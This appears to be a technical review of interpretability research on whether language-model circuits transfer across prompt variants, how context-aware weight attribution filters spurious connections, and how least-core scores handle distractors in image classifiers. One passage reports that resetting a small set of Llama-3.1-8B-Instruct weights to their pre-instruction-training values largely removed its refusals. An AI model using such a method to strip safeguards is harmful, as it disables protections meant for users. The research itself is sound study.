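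One attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 copies the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but the signals that direct it are very different in the two cases. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the signals correspond to more general cues, such as a repeating structure. A circuit diagram that showed only components would not show this difference, because the same head would appear in both cases. The descriptions are less certain, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than random text.

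Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by prompt template and then by language. Mostly the same components appeared in every language, but their signals were often specific to one language. Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, showed a similar pattern.

In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their distance in grammar (0.83) and in ancestry (0.88). In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of the four are Romance languages, so the correlations may reflect little more than the difference between English and the other three.

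These groupings show that the traces differ, but not whether the signals from one format would also work in another.

### When a circuit fails on a variant of its own task

In May 2026, Rai and colleagues tested this with whole circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter but not what the task asks for. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept another 200 prompts for testing. They then ran each circuit on the related variants and counted a failure if its faithfulness fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than random variation would explain. The table gives the number of pairs of variants with each result, over three models:

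| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits were much less faithful on prompts that differed from the ones used to find them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

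The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because the two variants may share a mechanism that one of them extends. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may also work for adding two, even if the circuit for two doesn't work for three. Most of the one-way results also come from entity binding, so they don't show that one-way failures are common across tasks.

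Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. It uses EAP-IG to score every connection on each prompt and marks the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score.
2. It compresses each prompt's list of marked connections, which can have a million entries, into 20 numbers.
3. It puts prompts with similar numbers into the same group, using a standard clustering algorithm, and finds a circuit for each group in the usual way.

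When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other variant, all of the name-completion prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The new circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of the seven pairs and did so more weakly in a fifth, while random groups produced a division in two.

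For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers had also told the algorithm how many variants to expect, which someone with an unsorted dataset wouldn't know. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because two prompts can have different attribution scores even if the model processes them in the same way.

### Circuits with almost nothing in common

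Two circuits for the same task in the same model can have few connections in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for name completion in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt with the rest of the model's connections set to zero.

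They conclude that a model can have several separate mechanisms for one task, but their own figures suggest some caution. Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Neither circuit could therefore do the task with the rest of the model running. The search selected connections for how well they did the task in isolation, so it may have assembled subnetworks that the intact model doesn't use in that form. Still, the result shows that a difference in structure doesn't prove that two prompts use different mechanisms.

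### Rare words and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) examines this problem with a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers made four versions of the task, each with words from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and a control version that sampled words according to their frequency. They extracted three circuits for each version in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 circuits in total.

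The circuits were found with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the model's connections and replaces the activation each one carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output distribution hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection.

The circuits' structure suggested that they specialised. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four larger models. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small compared with the noise. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Niu and colleagues' searches for entrainment heads were similarly unstable.

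Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the band-specific connections do. They started with a core of connections found in all five versions, added those found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other versions}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

If the added connections carried out a computation only for rare words, this ratio would be close to zero. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and 0.733 on the other bands, a ratio of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest ratio, 81%, but it is bad at the task.

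The connections found in all five versions recovered, by themselves, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the larger set of connections found in at least three versions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. There seem to be several usable routes, and slight differences in the prompts or random variation between runs can change which ones ACDC keeps.

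In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and put it into a second prompt, from either the same band or a different one. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

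A band's own connections still had a small advantage, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute it to their use of corrupted activations, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. However, zeros also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance, leaving little room to detect an advantage. With average activations, transfer efficiency was only 66% in the largest model, though the gains used to calculate that ratio were small. There may be slight specialisation that these tests can't detect.

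### Keeping connections or keeping components

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that the result depends on how one tests a circuit. Suppose an attention head feeds ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection intact and corrupts the other nine. A source-level test keeps all ten, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit. Source-level tests, which are standard in much of this research, are therefore more lenient.

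The core found in all five versions had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A core missing most of the connections it needs can therefore look nearly complete at the source level. These figures apply only to the shared core, so the 85-point difference can't be generalized to published circuits.

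A study that finds no functional difference also has to show that it could have found one. To do this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. In six of the ten models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on the later attention heads and that the memorised answers depended on the later MLP layers.

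In these six models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of the connections found in either, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so the connections for one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as different as copying and memory. It is less clear whether they would detect two similar ways of copying.

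On subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency between nouns from different frequency bands was 94% to 99%. Unlike in the copying task, the circuits for rare words were not larger, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") or illustrate it with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Yang, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that serve the same function in both cases in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (April 2026). They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the head promotes most. If one of the top ten tokens describes the task, such as "cities" for the capital-city task, they call the head a lexical task head.

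In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction prompts and example prompts shared an average of 73% of these heads over 17 tasks. The definition is fairly loose, since a head counts for a prompt style if it meets the condition on only 10% of that style's prompts. Patching gives stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into the model's run on a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from either style improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads could restore from about 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

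Yang and colleagues also found that the heads were more active on prompts the model answered correctly. Strengthening the heads corrected some of the wrong answers. So two wordings of a question can use the same circuit and still give different answers, because the heads respond more strongly to one wording than to the other.

But the styles don't share everything. Davidson and colleagues had earlier studied function vectors, another kind of internal task representation, and found that models use mostly different attention heads to produce them from instructions than from examples.

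### What changed, and what counted as the same

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they varied different things and compared circuits in different units:

| Study | What changed in the prompt | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Signals between components | Often different |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity, subject matter | Connections, with transfer tests | Often fail in one direction, rarely in both |
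| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections, with transfer tests | Interchangeable |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions or examples | Attention heads, with patching | Mostly shared |

Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the rule for copying unchanged, so the model probably doesn't need a new mechanism. Reversing the order of two names, however, can make a rule such as "choose the second name" stop working. The two studies that tested transfer agree where their tasks are most alike. Sequence completion, which also depends on copying, was the only task on which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

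The unit of comparison matters just as much. Franco and colleagues found that one head received different signals on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits can't show such a difference because they record only whether two components are connected. The researchers say they did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how the choice of unit affects the overlap between prompts' circuits, on six tasks and five models. For each prompt, it selected the top 10% of units, then checked what share of them were also in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. The same prompts seem to use almost the same circuit or almost entirely different ones, depending on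 the unit.

Neither figure establishes whether the prompts use the same mechanism. Large components recur partly because every task needs them. Removing another task's components hurt performance nearly as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The neurons may differ between prompts only because the wording differs. Those that did recur were much more specific to their task, with a difference of 29.4 points.

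The overlap between two circuits doesn't reliably show whether each works on the other's prompts. In the same study, two discovery methods applied to one task gave component circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did. Showing that two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms requires evidence that each circuit works better on its own prompts than on the others. The test should keep only the selected connections and repeat the extraction several times, so that random variation in the search isn't mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

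A successful transfer test doesn't show which parts of a circuit the model used on a particular prompt. A circuit that contains both X and Y from the opening example works on every prompt in the dataset, even though the model uses only one of them each time. To find out which one, we have to measure the effect of each connection on that particular prompt.

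## Do context-aware methods reduce spurious attribution?

Measuring a connection on one prompt shows its effect on that prompt, but a general description of a model has to combine effects across many prompts. Virtual weights alone are a poor basis for a general description because some of the largest connect features that never occur together. Context-aware methods are meant to correct this problem by making a score depend on the particular input, or on the inputs in which a component is used.

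### Weighting a connection by its use

Expected residual attribution (ERA), from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, multiplies a virtual weight by how active its source is when its target is active. Researchers at Anthropic later added a target-weighted version, TWERA. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ their strengths, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the tokens in a large body of text. Then

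$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}, \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the virtual weight from a knitting feature to a volcano feature is 3, but no text activates both. ERA and TWERA are then both zero. Suppose also that the weight from a museum feature to an "opening year" feature is 1. The museum feature has a strength of 2 on 1% of tokens, and the opening-year feature has a strength of 4 on those tokens and on another 1%. For this pair, ERA is 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02, and TWERA is (0.01 × 2 × 4)/(0.02 × 4) × 1 = 1. Both scores remove the connection with the larger weight and keep the other, which is correct if the knitting and volcano features never affect each other.

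Averaging over tokens can also hide connections that matter on a particular prompt. If the museum and opening-year features were both 100 times rarer, ERA would fall to 0.0002, although the connection would be just as strong whenever it was used. TWERA would stay at 1, but it does fall when only the source is rare. Suppose a source with a strength of 2 and a weight of 3 is active on one in every 1,000 of the target's tokens. On each of those tokens it adds 6 to the target, but its TWERA is only 0.006. Another source of the same strength, with a weight of 0.01, is active on all 1,000 and has a TWERA of 0.02. TWERA would therefore rank the second source higher, even on a prompt where the first is active and contributes 300 times as much.

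Both scores also miss inhibition. If a source always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero. This could hide important connections to Haiku's "can't answer" features, which known names suppress.

### Every connection in a small model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests weighting by use in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out all the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits. In the original model, these connections share parameters because they all pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, but once they are written out, each pair needs its own weight. The direct path from 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to 4,096 logits alone takes 21 million weights, and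 all six kinds of connection take 331 million. With a correction for the transcoder's error, this expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The researchers scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how far a weight moves the model's predictions, whether or not it improves them. It approximates the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the weight, using a quantity called Fisher information. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to the logit of token $j$,

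$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the whole model gives to token $j$. Suppose a weight adds 2 to a logit. If the token's probability is 0.5, the expression is 0.5. If the rest of the model has pushed the probability down to 0.001, it is only 0.002. A large weight to an implausible token therefore gets a low score.

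Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. In the example with a probability of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 if $j$ is the next token and lowers it by 0.57 if it isn't. The weight is helpful overall only if $j$ is correct more than about 28% of the time in such contexts. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a sample of the weights. They estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using 537 million tokens.

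The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful by this measure because the pair never occurs in the training data. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list. "T" ranks first, and "E", which completes ACETYLCHOLINE but follows "IN" less often, ranks second.

No single route through the model ranks "E" first in that word. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all three. Explaining the prediction by each route's top token would therefore give three wrong answers, even though the scores are accurate.

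Raw weights can also mislead about what activates a feature. One feature responds to the ends of lines in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if it depended on where a token is. Attention supplies nearly the opposite input from the same positions, so the two almost cancel. The most effective weights show that spaces and similar tokens suppress the feature, which leaves it active mainly at line breaks. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful.

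### What remains after filtering

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same number of weights by smallest size raised the loss far more. This is good evidence that weighting by use reduces spurious attribution, because most of the connections on the full map can be removed with little effect on the model.

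The filter doesn't remove every harmful weight. One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list, but other harmful ones stayed near the top, among helpful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

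The paper treats ineffective and harmful weights alike, which suits its aim of recovering the circuits that training favoured but doesn't suit attribution. Crediting an ineffective weight is spurious, but a harmful weight can change the output, as the café sentence did. Filtering by helpfulness would therefore remove the connections that explain some of the model's mistakes.

A more practical problem is that many weights remain. In a random sample of 7,765, nearly half (47.6%) were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of single removals, so removing many weights together could have a different effect. The researchers suspect that progress will come from a better set of features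 rather than a better filter. They found effectiveness quite similar to ERA and TWERA, so the exact formula doesn't seem to matter much.

The model was also still improving when its training ended, so the share of harmful weights might be different in one trained for longer.

### Learning which parts to keep

The scores so far treat each weight separately. *Matryoshka attribution* instead learns a ranking by removing many components at once. At each training step, the software draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and turns each component's score $S_i$ into a mask value

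$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k)$$

where it chooses $c_k$ so that the values add up to $k$. A component with $\alpha_i = 0.8$ contributes 80% of its normal output and 20% of its output on a different prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Since $k$ keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for circuits of every size, and a component can earn credit for what it does in combination with others.

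Olah and colleagues had already tried to find the real weights in their toy networks with four scores that take little compute: the weight's size, its expected residual attribution (ERA), the target-weighted version of ERA (TWERA), and how often the weight has an effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The four scores did better when the evaluation gave more credit for finding important weights than minor ones. On this kind of network, Matryoshka attribution separated the real weights from the rest more cleanly than ERA or TWERA did, and keeping only the weights it selected gave a lower loss than the intact network.

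If a method's loss is lower than the original network's, it has found a better network but hasn't necessarily described the original accurately. On our page about a museum's tax exemption, removing the weight from museums to tax law halved the error, even though that weight had affected the original network's reading of the page. Training a method to minimise loss favours dropping such weights.

The method also did well on real language models. It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of circuit discovery, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a faithfulness curve. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the score of 5.6 partly reflects circuits that exaggerate the model's preference. The paper points out this flaw and adds a measure of how small a circuit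 can be while still favouring the right answer. On that measure, integrated gradients was close behind or slightly ahead, depending on the type of component.

Another experiment tested whether the method attributes a behavior to weights that mainly serve other functions. The researchers used the method to rank the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how much their changes during instruction training contributed to refusals, then reset the top 1% to their values before that training. The model largely stopped refusing, while its score on an instruction-following test fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. Resetting the 1% chosen by a gradient method removed fewer refusals and lowered the score to 47.5. The gradient method seems to have selected many weights that the model needs for other tasks.

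Still, the learned ranking applies to a whole set of prompts, as an averaged circuit does, so it doesn't show which connections produced a given answer. The paper suggests training a network to produce separate scores for each example, but leaves that to future work.

### A source that helps some contexts and hurts others

Averaging over contexts causes a similar difficulty for parts of the input. Suppose regions $a$ and $b$ of a photo show a cat, and $D$ is a red marker that someone has added. The table gives invented values of the "cat" logit when only some parts are visible:

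| Cat regions visible | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

The marker raises the logit by 1 when at most one cat region is visible and lowers it by 1 when both are. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) use the term "contextual distractor" for a feature like this, which lowers the class score when added to the rest of the complete image.

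The marker's Shapley value is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, since it is equally likely to come first, second or last. The Shapley value belongs to a family called semivalues. If $r_k$ is the average effect of adding $D$ to contexts with $k$ other sources, a semivalue is

$$\phi_D = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

for some set of weights $w_k$ that add up to one. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight. The Banzhaf value treats every subset as equally likely, so here the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the marker gets 0.5. Putting all the weight on the largest context gives −1, which is the leave-one-out effect.

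The least core follows a different principle. The scores $x_i$ must add up to the value of the full input, and no group of sources $S$ should get much less than it achieves by itself:

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } S$$

The least core is the set of scores that satisfy this with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. In the example, the two cat regions reach 6 without the marker, so their scores must add up to at least $6 - \varepsilon$. The total is 5, which leaves at most $\varepsilon - 1$ for the marker. The marker reaches 1 alone, so its score must be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the marker's score is 0. The least core removes the credit that the Shapley value gives the marker, but it doesn't show that the marker lowered the final logit.

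### A marker, a fire and a flag

Nagarajan and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog photo and on 30% of the cat photos, so the marker was evidence for "dog". They divided each photo into 64 patches and replaced the patches they wanted to hide.

For each classifier, they selected 100 cat photos in which the marker raised the cat logit when the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat and lowered it when they gave a lot. On ViT-B/16, for example, the average effect was +0.92 in the weakest fifth of contexts and −1.33 in the strongest fifth. The marker patches then received these average scores:

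| Classifier | Least core | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

They also looked for natural distractors with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have marked features that the classifier responds to but that aren't part of the main object. In one photo of a stove, the fire raised the stove logit when few other patches were visible, but lowered it from 9.00 to 7.80 in a sampled context where much of the stove was visible. The Shapley value gave the fire 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85 and gave relatively more credit to the stove itself. A flag on a flagpole got 3.76 from the Shapley value and 1.77 from the least core, although it lowered the flagpole logit from 9.87 to 7.05 in one strong context.

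Across 354 such regions for ResNet-50, the Shapley value averaged 2.34 and the least core averaged 1.26. The difference was smaller for ViT-B/16, with averages of 2.18 and 1.65 over 108 regions. Each classifier also had 200 control regions, which affected the prediction without this change of sign. On these, the least core gave slightly more credit on average than the Shapley value, so it doesn't just give low scores to everything. However, the controls were selected differently, so other differences between the two groups may contribute to the result.

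The Shapley value of 3.60 is less clearly a spurious attribution, because it averages over partial views of the photo, and the fire did support "stove" in many of them. It would mislead someone who took it to mean that the fire made the model more confident in "stove" when it saw the complete photo. The least core's 0.85 is also positive, so it would mislead the same person, though less.

### Would leave-one-out have been enough?

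The proof behind the least core's advantage is short. The scores add up to $v(N)$, the value of the full input, and the constraint on everything except $D$ limits how little the rest can get. If $C$ is the rest of the input, then

$$x(D) \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$$

The first two terms on the right are the leave-one-out effect of $D$, so the least core can assign $D$ at most that effect plus $\varepsilon$. In our example, this upper limit is −1 + 1 = 0. Someone who already suspects the marker can measure the −1 effect with one extra run, without using $\varepsilon$.

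Nagarajan and colleagues compare their scores for distractors with semivalues but not with leave-one-out. Their results show that a simple average can remove the marker's extra credit if it favours larger contexts. When they raised the chance of each patch being visible in a weighted Banzhaf value from 0.2 to 0.8, the marker's score on ViT-B/16 went from 1.74 above the least core to 0.09 below it. They argue, reasonably, that weighting large contexts too heavily hides the support a feature gives in small ones. That support matters little, though, to someone asking about the complete photo.

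Leave-one-out can fail when there are two distractors. In Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, an invented example has four useful sources, worth 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, worth 5 each. All four useful sources together earn a bonus of 60, but only if both distractors are absent. The full input is worth 50. The leave-one-out scores follow from these rules, and the other columns are from the paper:

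| Source | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Least core, solver's choice | Least core, minimum norm | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Worth 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Worth 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Worth 14 | 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

Removing one distractor leaves the other in place, so the bonus stays lost and each distractor appears to help. Removing both would raise the value from 50 to 100. The distractors duplicate harm in the same way that the two grant documents duplicate evidence. The least core detects the harm because one of its constraints applies to the four useful sources as a group. Its advantage over leave-one-out is that nobody has to guess which sources to remove together.

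### Which scores, and from which groups?

All three least-core columns satisfy the definition with an $\varepsilon$ of 30, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one. The first is the solution the solver returned, and it gives one distractor a positive score. The minimum-norm rule picks the scores with the smallest sum of squares, which gives every useful source a score of 17.5. The nucleolus also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on, and here it also ranks the useful sources correctly. The guarantee proved by Nagarajan and colleagues holds for all three, but it covers only a distractor's total score. How the total is divided among a marker's patches still depends on the rule.

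The number of constraints is a bigger obstacle, because it doubles with every added source. Researchers therefore usually sample only some of the groups. Kera and colleagues tested the effect of sampling on 60 invented games with 10 or 14 players, using average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the distractors as more harmful than everything else. The minimum-norm rule scored 1.00 on distractors with every group included, 0.97 with half of the groups, and 0.88 with a tenth. Its precision on useful players hardly changed (0.98 with a tenth of the groups).

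With sampling, the Shapley value's average precision on distractors fell from 0.79 to 0.55, a larger drop than the least core's, so the least core's advantage grew. These averages don't support their claim that sampling can reduce that advantage, although sampling does make the least core less reliable.

This problem is more serious for the photos. With 64 patches there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups, and Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400. Each patch had an even chance of inclusion, so nearly all of the groups contained between 16 and 48 patches. The proof depends on the group that contains everything except the marker, which would almost never be sampled. They added only the empty image and the full one by hand. The marker's low scores are therefore an experimental finding, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Adding the missing group would restore the guarantee for a region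 that someone already suspects, but it requires the same run as leave-one-out.

Kera and colleagues propose the entropic least core, which replaces the largest shortfall with a smooth approximation and approaches the nucleolus as the approximation gets tighter. For games with 16 players, it took about 5 seconds, while an exact nucleolus solver timed out on half the runs and averaged 36 minutes on the rest. The method still uses the value of every group, so a prompt with 16 sentences would need 65,534 runs of the model before the calculation could start, compared with 17 for leave-one-out.

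Neither paper tests prompts for language models. Keegan Harris and colleagues have used the core to assign credit within a model's context, but Kera and colleagues point out that this version allows no negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely.
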